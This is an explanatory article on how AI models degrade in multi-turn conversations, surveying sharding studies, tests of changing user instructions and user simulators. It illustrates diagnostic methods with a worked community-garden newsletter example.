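The best-known test of this kind comes from *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation* (Laban, Hayashi and colleagues, 2026), first released in 2025. The paper won one of two Outstanding Paper awards at ICLR 2026, a major machine-learning conference. In *Announcing the ICLR 2026 Outstanding Papers*, the award committee (Kamath, Artzi and colleagues, 2026) acknowledged concerns that the models were dated but considered the method and conclusions still relevant. Testers can run the same test on their own assistant with the code from Microsoft's *Lost in Conversation*.

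### How the test works

Laban and colleagues started with requests from existing benchmarks. In one mathematics problem, Jay can build 20 snowballs an hour, but two melt every 15 minutes, and the task is to find how long he needs to make 60. In the sharded version, the user first asks how long it will be before Jay is ready for the snowball fight, then supplies one fact per turn.

A language model first split each request into separate pieces of information, discarding requests with fewer than three. It then rewrote the pieces as things a user might say, with the overall aim first and the rest worded to work in any order. To check that no information was lost, the team ran each request ten times in its original form, ten times with all the pieces in one prompt, and ten times with those pieces shuffled. They dropped a request if either version made from pieces scored below 80% of the original's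 score. Finally, they reviewed and edited every remaining request by hand. Preparing 100 requests took about three hours of manual work.

In most tasks, GPT-4o-mini plays the user. It sees the whole request and the conversation so far, chooses the piece that fits best (for example, one that answers a question the assistant has just asked), and rewords it lightly. It reveals at most one piece per turn. The assistant isn't told that more information is coming. Whenever the assistant attempts an answer, software extracts and scores it, and the conversation ends when an answer is correct or no pieces remain. The assistant gets the score of its best attempt. This favours the sharded version, because a model that receives the complete request gets only one attempt.

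The team tested 15 models, from the small Llama 3.1 8B to Gemini 2.5 Pro, on six tasks with 90 to 120 requests each. They ran every request ten times in each of three conditions. This produced more than 200,000 conversations and cost about $5,000. The table shows GPT-4.1's average scores out of 100.

| Task | What the model writes | Complete request | All pieces in one prompt | One piece per turn |
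|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code | A Python function | 96.6 | 88.7 | 72.6 |
| Database | A database query | 93.0 | 86.5 | 46.0 |
| Actions | Commands to other software | 94.7 | 98.5 | 62.9 |
| Math | The answer to a word problem | 91.7 | 89.7 | 70.7 |
| Captions | A caption for a table | 54.6 | 54.4 | 28.6 |
| Summary | A summary of 20 documents, with citations | 26.5 | 26.8 | 13.3 |

### How far scores fell

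Every model did worse on every task when the pieces came one at a time, and scores fell by 39% on average. This is a relative figure, so a drop from 90 to 55 counts as 39%. When all the pieces came in one prompt, models kept 95.1% of their original score on average. Most of the fall therefore came from spreading the pieces over several turns, and little came from rewording the request or breaking it into fragments.

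Scores fell almost as much for stronger models as for weaker ones. Averaged over the tasks, each model kept between 50% and 66% of its original score. GPT-4.1 kept 62%, about the same as Llama 3.1 8B. The two reasoning models, o3 and DeepSeek-R1, lost about as much as the others.

In the summary task, each request included a standing instruction to keep the summary within 300 words. Models largely kept to the limit when they received all the documents at once, but often exceeded it when the documents came in batches. Laban and colleagues cut the overlong summaries to 300 words before scoring them, so these violations did not contribute to the 39%.

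Spreading a task over several turns doesn't always make the results worse. In another test, the user supplied a German document two sentences at a time, and the model translated everything it had received so far. GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini did at least as well as when they received the whole document at once. A new sentence adds to a translation without changing the earlier part, whereas a new condition can change a whole database query. The gardener is therefore probably safer asking for five separate notices in one chat than adding five details to a single notice.

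### Aptitude and unreliability

An average can fall because the model can no longer do the task, or because it now does the task only some of the time. To distinguish these, Laban and colleagues ran each request repeatedly and calculated two figures from the set of scores, S:

aptitude = 90th percentile of S

unreliability = 90th percentile of S − 10th percentile of S

Suppose an assistant writes the work-day notice in ten separate runs of the same conversation, and the notices score 20, 20, 35, 50, 55, 60, 70, 80, 90 and 90. The average is 57. The 90th percentile is 90 and the 10th is 20, so aptitude is 90 and unreliability is 70. If all ten notices had scored 57, the average would be the same, but aptitude would be 57 and unreliability zero. Starting the conversation again would often improve the score in the first case but never in the second.

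Giving requests in pieces lowered aptitude by about 16% on average and raised unreliability by 112%. The gap between good and bad runs of the same request grew from about 24 points to 50. Gemini 2.5 Pro had the highest aptitude (83) and the lowest unreliability (13) on complete requests. When requests were given in pieces, its aptitude fell to 71 and its unreliability rose to 50, no better than average.

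These figures may understate the loss of ability. Four of the six tasks are pass/fail, so each run on them scores either 0 or 100. A model that solves a request in only two of ten runs still has an aptitude of 100 on it, so a drop from ten successes to two would count entirely as unreliability. The result shows that models can usually still reach the right answer in some runs, but not that they come close in most runs.

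Reducing the randomness in the model's choice of words didn't solve the problem. With randomness at its lowest setting for both the assistant and the simulated user, GPT-4o's unreliability was 2.8 on complete requests and 29.7 on sharded ones. Some variation still remains at this setting, and a small difference in an early reply can change the rest of the conversation.

### Two pieces or eight

One piece per turn is an extreme way to give a request, so the team also tested larger pieces. They took 31 requests that each had eight pieces and merged pieces to make versions of the same task with two to seven.

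Splitting a request into just two pieces made both models less reliable. GPT-4o's aptitude fell from 100 on the complete request to 87 with two pieces, and its unreliability rose from 19 to 49. GPT-4o-mini's unreliability rose from 32 to 45. Laban and colleagues conclude that the number of pieces makes little difference once there is more than one. That fits GPT-4o-mini, whose unreliability showed no clear trend between three pieces and eight. It fits GPT-4o less well, since its unreliability kept rising, to 71 with eight pieces. These requests were also more complicated than most in the study, which usually had three to five pieces, so splitting a simpler request in two might do less harm.

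### What the test leaves out

The paper calls its study a stress test and lists three main limits: a program plays the user, the tasks are analytical, and everything is text in English. The second limit matters most for the newsletter. The study doesn't establish whether models get lost in creative work such as a thank-you note, where many different versions would do, unlike a database query, which is right or wrong. The captions and summaries are the closest it comes to creative work, and GPT-4.1's scores on those fell by about half.

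The study also doesn't establish why models get lost. Its authors attribute the problem to several model behaviors, chiefly answering too early and then relying on those answers, while another team attributes it to the user's messages.

### Whether ambiguous messages are to blame

Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Intent Mismatch Causes LLMs to Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation*, argue that the models can do the tasks but can't tell what the user wants. They divide a model's performance into two parts:

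P(reply | conversation) = Σ P(reply | intent) × P(intent | conversation)

The sum is over everything the user might mean. The first factor is the model's ability to carry out a known intent, which shouldn't change much from one conversation to another. The second is its ability to work out the intent from the conversation, and Liu and colleagues attribute the failure to this factor.

They argue that people compress what they want into short, vague messages, and that the same message can express many intentions. A detail the user leaves out isn't in the context, so no amount of reasoning can recover it. The model then assumes the user means what a typical user would mean. Guessing early is a sensible response to training that rewards helpful answers and penalises evasive ones. A larger model only gets better at guessing what the typical user wants, which doesn't help a user who wants something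 else. They conclude that neither scale nor better training is enough on its own, because the system also needs information about how the particular user tends to express things.

They offer three pieces of evidence. In the results from Laban and colleagues, models of very different ability keep about 60% of their original score. (The paper calls this figure the share lost, apparently by mistake.) Newer models still get lost, including GPT-5.2, which fell from more than 90% on complete requests to 48.5% on sharded ones. And forgetting doesn't seem to be the cause, because a memory tool that retrieved facts from earlier turns raised GPT-4o-mini's score only from 53.6% to 56.5%.

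The problem with this argument is that when a sharded conversation runs to the end without a correct answer, the assistant has received every piece of the request. Models keep 95% of their score when given those same pieces in one prompt. The simulated user's rewording can't explain much of the difference either, since hand checks found that 96% of its messages fully conveyed exactly one piece. By the last turn, the context differs from the single prompt mainly in that the assistant's own replies separate the pieces.

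Liu and colleagues accept that the model "usually has access to the raw information" but say it can't tell how to apply it. Their own remedy suggests that a model can. A second model, the Mediator, rewrites the conversation as one complete request, which raises GPT-5.2's score to 72.6%. It works from the transcript and a short list of general rules, such as taking facts only from the user's messages. The published examples of these rules don't describe any particular user's habits, so the Mediator seems to recover the user's intent from the conversation itself.

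The constant 60% is also an average over tasks, which hides differences between models on individual tasks. On the actions task, Command A, a model from Cohere, kept 73% of its score and Gemini 2.5 Pro kept 37%, though both received the same pieces. If the ambiguity of the messages set the limit, models should lose similar amounts on the same task.

The claim about training does not hold up well either. *Found in Conversation* (2026) reports that training a model on its own single-turn behaviour largely closes the gap on sharded requests. In *Mitigating Lost in Multi-turn Conversation via Curriculum RL*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2026) propose another method, which rewards the model both for answering correctly and for declining to answer.

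The argument is stronger for the middle of a conversation, and for real users. At turn 2 the gardener hasn't yet mentioned the postcard, so the assistant can only guess at the length or ask. She may never mention it. Laban and colleagues cite an experiment in which people who had to convey a complete request through a chat window did so only 34% of the time. If a user never gives a detail, the limit that Liu and colleagues describe is real, but a test that reveals every piece doesn't measure it.

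### When the assistant can look things up

Many assistants search a collection of documents before each reply and add what they find to the context. In *Lost in Conversation or Lost in Translation*, Handa and Azad (2026) tested whether this protects assistants when a request arrives a piece at a time. They took 750 questions that each require several facts, such as "Who married a man who starred in *Marcus Welby, M.D.*?", and split each one into pieces. They then ran 1.5 million conversations with ten models and seven search methods, and scored answers from 0 to 100 by how closely the words matched the correct answer.

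The average fall was 11.7% when the search used all the user's messages so far, and 16.3% when it used only the latest one. Without any search, the fall was 17%. The table shows results for five of the models when the search used all the messages.

| Model | Average, complete question | Average, sharded | Unreliability, complete question | Unreliability, sharded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 57.4 | 52.0 | 11.4 | 16.4 |
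| Qwen3.6 27B | 52.4 | 49.3 | 12.6 | 19.6 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 49.4 | 44.0 | 13.5 | 20.4 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 44.3 | 43.6 | 7.6 | 15.0 |
| Qwen3 14B | 39.0 | 29.5 | 9.9 | 15.5 |

Gemma 4 31B kept 98% of its score. This is further evidence that fragmentary messages need not cause a large loss, though only for questions with short factual answers. But its unreliability nearly doubled. Its best runs improved and its worst got worse, so its average changed little. A tester who ran each question once would probably have concluded that the conversation made no difference to Gemma.

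Rewording lowered scores far more here than in the original study. Averaged over the seven search methods, scores fell by 5.8 points when the pieces were put in a single prompt, and spreading them over turns recovered 0.6 of those points. BM25, a keyword search, finds passages that share words with the query, so its scores fell by 11.7 points when the question became a list of conversational fragments. Spreading the fragments over turns recovered 5.2 of those points, because each turn gave the system another chance to find what it had missed. Search methods that first used a language model to pick out names or keywords lost much less from rewording.

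Handa and Azad compared pairs of conversations in which the search had found every passage needed, for both the complete question and the sharded one. The sharded version still scored 11.6 points lower, with losses ranging from 4 points for Gemma 4 31B to 19 for Qwen3 14B. A company whose assistant searches documents should therefore record what each search returns, because a better search won't help a model that already has the evidence and fails to use it.

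The smaller average loss doesn't prove that search protects a model, because the tasks differ too, and even the models without search lost much less than 39%. One possible reason for the smaller losses is that the models attempted an answer less often. With search, they attempted an answer in only 44% of their replies in sharded conversations and asked for clarification in 41%.

### How closely simulated users resemble real ones

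Running 200,000 conversations with real people would cost too much, so nearly all of this evidence depends on programs that play the user. Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, measured how realistic such programs are. They had 451 people carry out 165 customer-service tasks with an AI agent, then 31 simulators do the same tasks with the same agent. They combined several measures of behaviour, task success and ratings of the agent into a score out of 100. Groups of people scored 92.7 when compared with one another. The best simulator scored 76.0, and GPT-4o-mini, the model that plays the user in the sharding studies, scored 72.1.

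The simulators were too easy to deal with. They gave more information up front than people did, were more polite, and pushed back less when the agent made a mistake. Only 1% of GPT-4o's messages were short, compared with 29% of people's. The agent succeeded in 63.6% of conversations with people but in up to 77.8% with simulators.

Other comparisons of simulated users with real people have had mixed results. *Lost in Simulation* (Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues, 2026) compared simulated users with people in the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria. An agent's success rate varied by up to nine points depending on which model played the user. Tests with simulated users understated agents' performance on hard tasks and overstated it on moderately difficult ones. The simulated users were least accurate as stand-ins for speakers of Indian English and African American English. *SimulatorArena*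 (2025) is more favourable, concluding that simulators can be an effective, cheap substitute for people when evaluating assistants over several turns.

Models that stick well to an assigned task tend to be bad at sounding like users. Gul, Laban and colleagues (2026), in *Towards User Simulators That Stay On Task And Still Sound Natural*, found that only 10.2% of GPT-5.6 Sol's simulated conversations passed as human with at least one of three automatic detectors. They trained a simulator to do both, and 46.2% of its conversations were usable by their standard, compared with 14.1% for the best earlier simulator.

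It isn't clear whether realistic users would make the 39% fall larger or smaller. Laban and colleagues expect it to be larger, because real people misunderstand, leave things out and give up. But their simulated user rarely objects to a wrong answer. The gardener would say if a notice gave the wrong date, and that correction would help the assistant. The customer-service results don't settle the question either, because those simulators could reveal too much at once, while the simulated user in the sharding test can reveal only one piece per turn.

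Zhou and colleagues recommend using simulators for broad comparisons and then having people repeat a smaller set of tasks, some easy and some hard. If the assistants rank the same with people as with simulators, the simulated results are more trustworthy. The company behind the newsletter tool could do this by giving a few dozen volunteers the facts for a notice and asking them to use the tool to write it as they normally would.

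## Testing instructions that change during a conversation

In a sharded request, each new message adds to what the user has already said, but users also change or withdraw earlier instructions. The gardener might ask for a notice about Saturday's work day, move the event to Sunday two messages later, and then ask for an email to the hardware shop instead. The assistant then has to stop using the instructions that were replaced, and a test has to measure whether it does.

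### Building a conversation backwards

Conversations with many changes take a lot of work to score, because someone has to determine the right answer to each one. In *LLMs Get Lost in Evolving User Intent*, Tack, Laban and Neville (2026) avoid this by taking a benchmark task with a known answer, making it the user's final request, and inventing a conversation that leads up to it. The benchmark's grader can then score the final reply.

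The history contains three kinds of change. The user can reveal a detail (after asking for a restaurant in New York, she mentions that she is vegan), revise a detail (New York becomes Brooklyn), or switch tasks (from finding a restaurant to booking a table). A language model first separates the original task into a goal and its conditions. To prepare a revision, it replaces a correct value with a wrong one, which the user gives first and later corrects. To prepare a switch, it invents an earlier task that shares some of the conditions and leads naturally to the real one. Software then orders the changes so that each wrong value comes before its correction and the user finishes specifying one task before moving to the next. In most of the tests, templates turn the changes into messages with openings such as "Wait, I forgot to mention".

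GPT-5.1 checks that the separated task still has the same answer as the original, and that conditions invented for an earlier task don't affect the answer to the last one. None of the checks tests whether an invented value is possible. In one sample message, the user "corrects" a geometry problem by saying that a regular hexagon divides into eight equilateral triangles, when it divides into six.

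### Which changes do the most harm

Tack and colleagues tested nine models on 200 school mathematics problems, 100 database queries, 100 web searches and 50 software repairs. The main test made six changes over seven turns, two of each kind. In mathematics, GPT-5.5 scored 99.0% when it received the whole problem in one message and 80.5% after the six changes. All nine models lost between 16 and 22 points. GPT-5.5 lost less on the other tasks. The middle rows of the table give its scores when the conversation contained only one kind of change.

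| Changes before the final reply | Mathematics | Database queries | Web search | Software repair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (one message) | 99.0 | 80.0 | 65.0 | 86.0 |
| Two rounds of revealed details | 96.0 | 76.0 | 46.0 | 80.0 |
| Two revisions | 97.0 | 77.0 | 61.0 | 90.0 |
| Two switches of task | 87.5 | 65.0 | 62.0 | 82.0 |
| All six | 80.5 | 71.0 | 57.0 | 80.0 |

Switching tasks did the most harm in mathematics and database queries, possibly because models lose track of which question is current. When the team asked GPT-5.1 after each turn of a mathematics conversation what the user now wanted, it was right 96% of the time with two revisions but 82% with two switches. Models also did worse when more details arrived after a switch than when the switch was the last change. Reasoning before each reply didn't help GPT-5.1, which scored 82.0% on the mathematics conversations with reasoning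 and 83.0% without.

In web search, revealing details was the most harmful change, lowering GPT-5.5's score by 19 points. The model did better when the conversation also contained revisions and switches. With 100 tasks, each score has a margin of error of about ten points, so part of this difference may be chance. The model could also run up to 50 searches per turn, so longer conversations gave it more chances to find the answer.

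Three models, including GPT-5.1, scored zero on software repair after six changes, but this is weak evidence that they misunderstood the user. Several models ran out of the 100 tool calls they could make per turn, mostly by exploring the code instead of changing it. Two other models could make 200. A tester should count runs that reach the limit separately, as with unfinished replies.

GPT-5.5's three-point loss from revealed details in mathematics isn't directly comparable to the 21 points GPT-4.1 lost on mathematics problems in the 2025 sharding study, so the difference doesn't by itself show great progress. The new test spreads the details over only three turns and scores only the final reply, while the 2025 study revealed a single piece per turn and took the best attempt. The new test also uses only problems that can support all three kinds of change. And GPT-5.2, a fairly recent model,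 still lost about half its score when Liu and colleagues gave it sharded requests.

### Replaced values and withdrawn requirements

A user may also drop a requirement without replacing it. IntentFlux, the benchmark in which Zhang and colleagues record changes as Add, Delete and Replace, tests both dropped requirements and replaced values. A simulated user might ask for a program in one language and later choose another, or impose a constraint and then withdraw it. In the last message, the user asks for the final answer without repeating the requirements.

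The team ran eight models on 125 tasks at three levels of difficulty. Harder conversations had more replaced values, more withdrawn requirements and more turns. For four of the models, the table gives the percentage of tasks on which each earned full marks.

| Model | Final request in one message | Easy conversations | Hard conversations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 59.2 | 34.4 | 18.4 |
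| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 63.2 | 38.4 | 26.4 |
| GPT-5.4 | 60.8 | 37.6 | 22.4 |
| Qwen3.6 Plus | 64.0 | 44.8 | 19.2 |

The scores in the first column are low mainly because 42 of the tasks ask for a summary or a description of a table, and full marks on these are very rare. Gemini 3.5 Flash earned full marks on none of them. On the other 83 tasks, it succeeded 79 times when it got the request in one message and 33 times after a hard conversation. On the 21 database queries, the number of correct answers fell by 16.

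These losses are much larger than those in the seven-turn test, but the conversations are also longer and include withdrawn requirements. In a larger set of 627 tasks, they average 37 turns at the hardest level. The design can't separate the effects of replaced values, withdrawn requirements and conversation length, because all three increase together. The effect also depends on the task. In the larger set, Gemini's score on one group of programming problems fell from 58% in easy conversations to 27% in hard ones, while its score on commands to other software rose from 66% to 71%.

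A model can fail after an instruction changes even when it has stopped following the old one. Zhang and colleagues found that when the user withdrew a requirement, models often correctly left it out of the final answer. When the user replaced a value in a command, a common mistake was to put the new value in the wrong field. A planner asked to move the gardener's event to Sunday would make this mistake by writing "Sunday" where the meeting place should be. The notice would be useless even though the planner had registered the change.

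A test can also hide the problem if its simulated user restates the final request near the end, because this makes the assistant look better at tracking changes than it is. In a separate trial, Qwen3.5-122B used live tools for tasks such as deliveries and travel bookings. It averaged 0.697 out of 1 when the request stayed the same and 0.594 when it changed. When the simulated user restated the final request near the end, the average was 0.720.

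### Whether changes or extra turns cause the fall

A conversation with more changes usually has more turns, so a tester needs a control to separate the effect of the changes from the effect of length. In Zhang and colleagues' control, the user stated the complete final request in the first message, then sent neutral messages that changed nothing until the conversation was as long as the one with changes. Qwen3.5-122B averaged 0.778 with a single message, 0.734 in the control and 0.469 in the conversation with changes.

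The number of turns alone therefore can't explain most of this model's drop in score. But the control doesn't isolate the effect of changing an instruction, because it gives the whole request at once, while the user in the changing conversation also adds requirements over several turns. Splitting a request this way (sharding) can lower scores by itself. The difference of 0.265 combines that effect with the effects of replaced values, withdrawn requirements, wording and message order. Its size is also uncertain, since the same model scored 0.367 on conversations of medium difficulty in another comparison.

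The control's results varied by task. In mathematics, Qwen solved 20 of 21 problems when given each in one message, but only 14 in each of the control and the changing conversation, so the changes did no additional harm. The team attributes the control's failures to the model committing to an answer too early. On ten short programming tasks, the model solved all ten in the control but only four with changes.

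Tack and colleagues ran a similar control in mathematics with GPT-5.1 and found no harm from extra turns. The model scored 87.0% in four turns with one change of each kind, and 87.5% when the user repeated messages to stretch the conversation to seven turns. With six changes in seven turns, it scored 82.0%. That is 11 fewer problems out of 200 than with repeated messages, which could be chance, and the repeated messages may have helped by reminding the model of the request. All of these conversations revealed the request gradually, unlike the IntentFlux control.

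Together, the two controls make it likely that changing instructions is harmful in itself. Neither is strong enough to show how large the harm is, and each covers only one model.

### When an old value comes up again

A tester can check whether a model is using a superseded instruction by looking at which wrong answer it gives. *When Context Changes* (Guo, Fang and colleagues, 2026) uses this method. In its simplest test, the model reads a prompt that repeatedly gives a new value to the same variable, with unrelated lines in between, and must then state the current value. Of 333 wrong answers from Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, 331 were earlier values of that variable. The model was nearly perfect on equally long prompts that never changed the value.

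A model is more likely to answer with an old value if someone mentions that value again near the question. The team tested this with conversations in which a user changes a preference, for example from visual learning to reading. In the first version, the user later mentioned the old preference without explaining why. When that mention came near the question, Qwen answered with an old value 75.5% to 94.5% of the time. Many of those answers are defensible, since a user who brings up visual learning again may have gone back to it.

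The researchers then made the later mention explicitly historical, with wording such as "no longer current". They kept the messages identical and changed only the mention's position. Moving it closer to the question raised the rate at which Qwen gave old values from 14.8% to 36.7%. GPT-4o gave no old values in either position.

Stronger models are much harder to mislead this way, but they still fail on some difficult updates. With 256 old values in the prompt, GPT-4o returned one of them in 32 of 36 cases even when it reasoned briefly first, while GPT-5 and Gemini answered all 36 correctly. On a set of procurement and scheduling problems whose constraints changed, four reasoning models chose the best option in 88 to 95 of 96 cases. However, on logs of 2,048 warehouse and software operations, GPT-5.6 Sol answered only 9 of 40 questions about the current state correctly, and Claude Opus 4.8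 answered 18. Both answered all 40 correctly when shown the final state. Working through such a log is more like doing a long calculation than noticing that a user has changed her mind, and nine of Opus's failures were replies that hit the output limit.

The form of the question affects whether these errors are visible. On an existing benchmark of changing preferences, Qwen was about equally accurate when it wrote its own answer and when it chose from a list. But 82.1% of its wrong written answers were old preferences, compared with 29.4% of its wrong choices. Guo and colleagues conclude that multiple choice hides the use of old values but doesn't prevent it. A tester who wants to catch an assistant following superseded instructions should therefore let it write its own answers.

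### Changes the user never states

An event can make an earlier instruction out of date without the user mentioning the instruction. *HorizonBench* (Li, Paranjape and colleagues, 2026) tests this with 360 simulated users, each with a six-month history averaging about 4,300 turns. In one example, a restaurant owner going through a breakup likes to hear stories. Then her restaurant burns, she wins an award, and she decides to run for city council. The software that generated her history records that she now prefers step-by-step plans. The model has to choose which of five replies suits her.

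Claude Opus 4.5 scored highest of 25 models, at 52.8%. Most models scored at or below 20%, the rate for random guessing. But the team kept only questions that five models all got wrong without seeing the history, so the right option tends to be one that models don't pick by default. A model that ignored the history would probably score below 20%. The overall score also includes questions about preferences that never changed, which make up 41% of the total.

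The models' wrong answers are better evidence that they rely on old preferences. When models erred on a changed preference, they chose the original one more than a third of the time, compared with the quarter expected from picking at random among the four wrong options. Still, it isn't obvious that running for office makes someone want plans instead of stories, and the "correct" reply in the example asks the candidate to picture herself as the Liberty Bell, which is not really a step-by-step plan. A test like this needs people to answer the same questions.

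Barlark's *Your Assistant Remembers Everything You Said and Believes None of What Happened Since* (2026) describes a study that reportedly tested nine models on 27,720 items. It reports that models acted on changes implied by events between 2.2% and 13.3% of the time, compared with 93.3% for people. The models were almost always right when users stated the change outright. Barlark is a website written by a language model and carries a warning that it may be wrong, so these figures are provisional until checked against the study, which the article links to and whose data and code have been released.

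If the figures are correct, they depend heavily on how researchers present the test. Barlark reports that accuracy improved by 52 points when they presented the exchange as an ordinary conversation instead of an evaluation. But assistants then began to override preferences that users had stated explicitly. The newsletter tool, for example, might drop the gardener's ban on bullet points because she mentioned that her members are busy. Tests of implied changes should therefore include events that *don't* justify a change.

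Tools that store memories across conversations don't yet solve the problem of changing instructions. Li, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Why Bother Me Again?*, simulated four people who used a personal assistant over four months. Each person changed five preferences about the assistant's behaviour after one of its actions had an unwanted consequence. The four memory systems tested adapted poorly to these changes. Those that searched past conversations chose the right behaviour no more often than an assistant with no memory. A system that kept notes in files did better but applied preferences in the wrong settings, such as a work preference in personal matters.

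### One conversation worked through

The conversation below combines these changes into a test for the newsletter tool. The last column lists signs that a superseded instruction is still affecting the reply.

| Turn | The gardener's message | Kind of change | Where the old instruction would surface |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Write a notice for Saturday's work day. Meet at the north gate, and tell Ruth if you're coming so that she can order lunch. | None | Nowhere yet |
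| 2 | It starts at ten. | Detail revealed | Nowhere yet |
| 3 | Sorry, it's Sunday, not Saturday. | Detail revised | The notice gives Saturday as the day |
| 4 | We're not doing lunch after all. | Requirement withdrawn, partly by implication | The notice mentions lunch, or still asks people to contact Ruth |
| 5 | Some members had kept Saturday free, so make the day really clear. | Old value mentioned again | The event moves back to Saturday |
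| 6 | Now write to the hardware shop and ask to borrow three wheelbarrows for it. | Task switched | The email asks for a loan on Saturday, or addresses the shop as a volunteer |
| 7 | The council has padlocked the north gate until next month. Write a reminder for members. | Change implied by an event | The reminder sends members to the north gate without comment |

Turn 3 is harder than it looks because the context by then probably contains "Saturday" at least three times (once in the gardener's first message and once in each of the assistant's drafts) but "Sunday" only once.

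At turn 4, the gardener cancels lunch without mentioning Ruth. The only reason to contact Ruth was to order lunch, so most readers would also drop the line about contacting her. Someone might still want a headcount, so the tester should mark that line as disputed.

A program that searches for the word "Saturday" would work at turn 3 if the notice just gives the date, but at turn 5 it could mark a good reply as wrong. "The work day is on Sunday, not Saturday" contains the word and is exactly what the gardener asked for. The grader has to check which day the notice gives for the event.

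At turn 7, the gardener hasn't named a different gate, so the assistant shouldn't choose one. It could ask where to meet, or leave the place blank in the reminder and point that out. A tester should score this turn separately from turns 3 to 6, where the gardener states the changes.

To measure how much the changes themselves matter, the tester can run two more versions of the conversation up to turn 6. In the first, a single message asks for the wheelbarrow email and gives the correct day, time and place. In the second, the gardener takes the same six turns and still asks for the notice first, but she says Sunday from the start and never mentions lunch or Ruth, and neutral messages fill turns 3 to 5. If the email is worse in the second version than in the first, the earlier turns or the switch from notice to email caused the drop. If it is worse still in the original conversation, the revised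 day, the cancelled lunch and the second mention of Saturday caused the extra loss.

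## Finding why an assistant stopped following an instruction

Suppose the newsletter tool follows the gardener's ban on bullet points for 15 turns. At turn 16 she writes "List the jobs for Sunday", and the reply has bullets. The model may have lost track of the ban, copied the layout of an earlier reply, or read "list" as a request for bullets. Each cause produces the same bad reply but needs a different fix. A tester can often find the cause by changing one thing about the conversation and generating the reply again.

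### Five comparisons

The tester saves the conversation up to the message that produced the bad reply and checks that the ban is still in the context. The tester needs many replies to each version below, because a single failure may be due to chance.

The tester first puts the active instructions, the facts and the final request in one prompt, along with any earlier reply the request depends on, such as a notice the gardener wants shortened. If the assistant still uses bullets, the conversation isn't the cause, and the tester should go back to the tests of wording and of kinds of instruction. If the assistant now complies, something about the conversation caused the failure.

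To test whether length alone causes the failure, the tester adds neutral turns to the one-prompt version, between the instructions and the final request. These turns should leave the task unchanged, as in the IntentFlux control, and the assistant's replies in them should follow every instruction.

Deleting the assistant's earlier replies from the original conversation shows whether those replies are the problem. A short placeholder for each deleted reply keeps the user and assistant turns alternating. Deletion also shortens the context, so it's worth running another version that replaces the replies with unrelated text of the same length.

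The tester can also ask the model to list the active instructions. If the model gives the word limit as 150 after the gardener raised it to 250, it has misjudged which instruction is in force. A correct list shows less, because a model can state a problem when asked and still ignore it during a task. *Silent Arbitration* (2026) gave models two conflicting personas. When the models were asked whether the personas were compatible, 96% of responses raised the conflict in some form, but half of the responses to ordinary tasks didn't mention any tension.

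It is best to ask this question in a separate copy of the conversation, because asking can change what the model does next. Camassa and Shiller (2026), in *Do as I Say, Not as I Do*, asked models to predict whether they would follow an instruction or continue a pattern that contradicted it. Claude Sonnet 4.6 followed the instruction 41% of the time without the question and 14% after it, while GPT-5.2's rate rose from 10% to 33%.

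Finally, the tester restates the active instructions just before the reply. Laban and colleagues do this with sharded requests either by adding a single recap at the end or by repeating all the earlier pieces at every turn. The single recap is better for diagnosis because it leaves the rest of the conversation unchanged. If it works, a reminder is enough, but the tester still doesn't know why the original instruction failed, because a reminder could help against distance, copying and confusion about which rule is current.

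Testing a conflict between the system prompt and the user requires one more control, a version in which both instructions come through the same channel. *How Language Models Choose Sides*, by Balp-Straffon, Hsu and colleagues, made this comparison and found that some of the eight models tested followed the system prompt less often than the control predicted. Moving a rule into the system prompt could make those models less likely to follow it.

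*IHEval* (2025) gives an example of this step-by-step method, using older models and formatting rules. Models scored 85.9 when the rule accompanied the request, 83.5 when it moved to the system prompt, and 79.6 when one harmless turn came between the system prompt and the request. The score then fell to 68.9 and 59.5 as more of that earlier turn contradicted the rule. The extra turn lowered the score by about four points, and the contradictions lowered it by about 20 more.

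### A worked case with invented scores

The scores below are invented. They show how many of 100 replies to "List the jobs for Sunday" avoid bullets in each version of the newsletter conversation.

| Version | Replies without bullets (invented) |
|---|---|
| Original conversation | 52 |
| Everything in one prompt | 96 |
| One prompt, then neutral turns | 90 |
| Original, earlier replies deleted | 81 |
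| Original, instructions restated | 88 |
| Original, replies deleted and instructions restated | 94 |

In a separate copy, 97 of 100 lists of active instructions include the ban.

The assistant can write the notice without bullets. The word "list" can't be the whole explanation, because it also appears in the one-prompt version. The score was six points lower with the neutral turns, but with 100 replies per version that could be chance. The assistant can still find the ban on bullets in nearly every run, so forgetting is unlikely to explain the 48 failures.

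Deleting the earlier replies gains 29 points and restating the instructions gains 36. These gains add up to 65 points, but the original conversation is only 44 points below the one-prompt version, so the two changes must fix many of the same failures. Once the instructions are restated, deleting the earlier replies adds only six points. It would be wrong to report that the earlier replies "account for" 29 points of the failure, because the size of each effect depends on what else the tester has already changed.

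The next step is to read the earlier replies. Suppose the reply at turn 14 listed tools with dashes, and the gardener didn't mind. The tester can rewrite that reply as prose and leave the others unchanged. If the score rises to about 81, that reply caused most of the drop.

### Building on early guesses

Laban and colleagues trace the losses on sharded requests to four behaviours. Models write too much, offer complete answers too soon, fill in missing details with wrong assumptions, and rely too heavily on their earlier attempts. An assistant asked for a work-day notice might invent a meeting place at turn 1 and still include it at turn 4, after the gardener has supplied everything else.

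This account fits the conversations, but requests that get bad early answers may just be harder. Removing the early answers tests the account more directly. Huang, Choshen and colleagues (2026) did this with sharded mathematics problems in *Do LLMs Benefit From Their Own Words?*, and accuracy partly recovered. The earlier replies therefore caused only part of the loss.

They also tested four models, from the small Qwen3-4B to GPT-5.2, on real conversations from two public collections. The models answered the later messages with different amounts of the conversation history, and GPT-5 compared their answers. Replacing each earlier reply with a one-sentence summary often gave better answers than keeping the full text. Keeping only the user's messages lowered quality modestly, while deleting the whole history lowered it substantially.

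Keeping only the latest exchange also worked well in many cases, partly because 36.4% of the later messages made sense on their own. But it would delete standing instructions given earlier, such as the ban on bullet points in turn 1 of the newsletter conversation.

Huang and colleagues use the term "context pollution" for errors or habits that spread from one reply to later ones. A judge model found it in 104 of 729 GPT-5.2 replies, or 14.3%, and in 59 of 150 conversations. Most often, the model stuck with the content or style of an earlier reply even though the user had asked for something else. In one coding conversation, a user asked the model to replace one method of plotting data with another, and it carried over a setting that suited only the old method.

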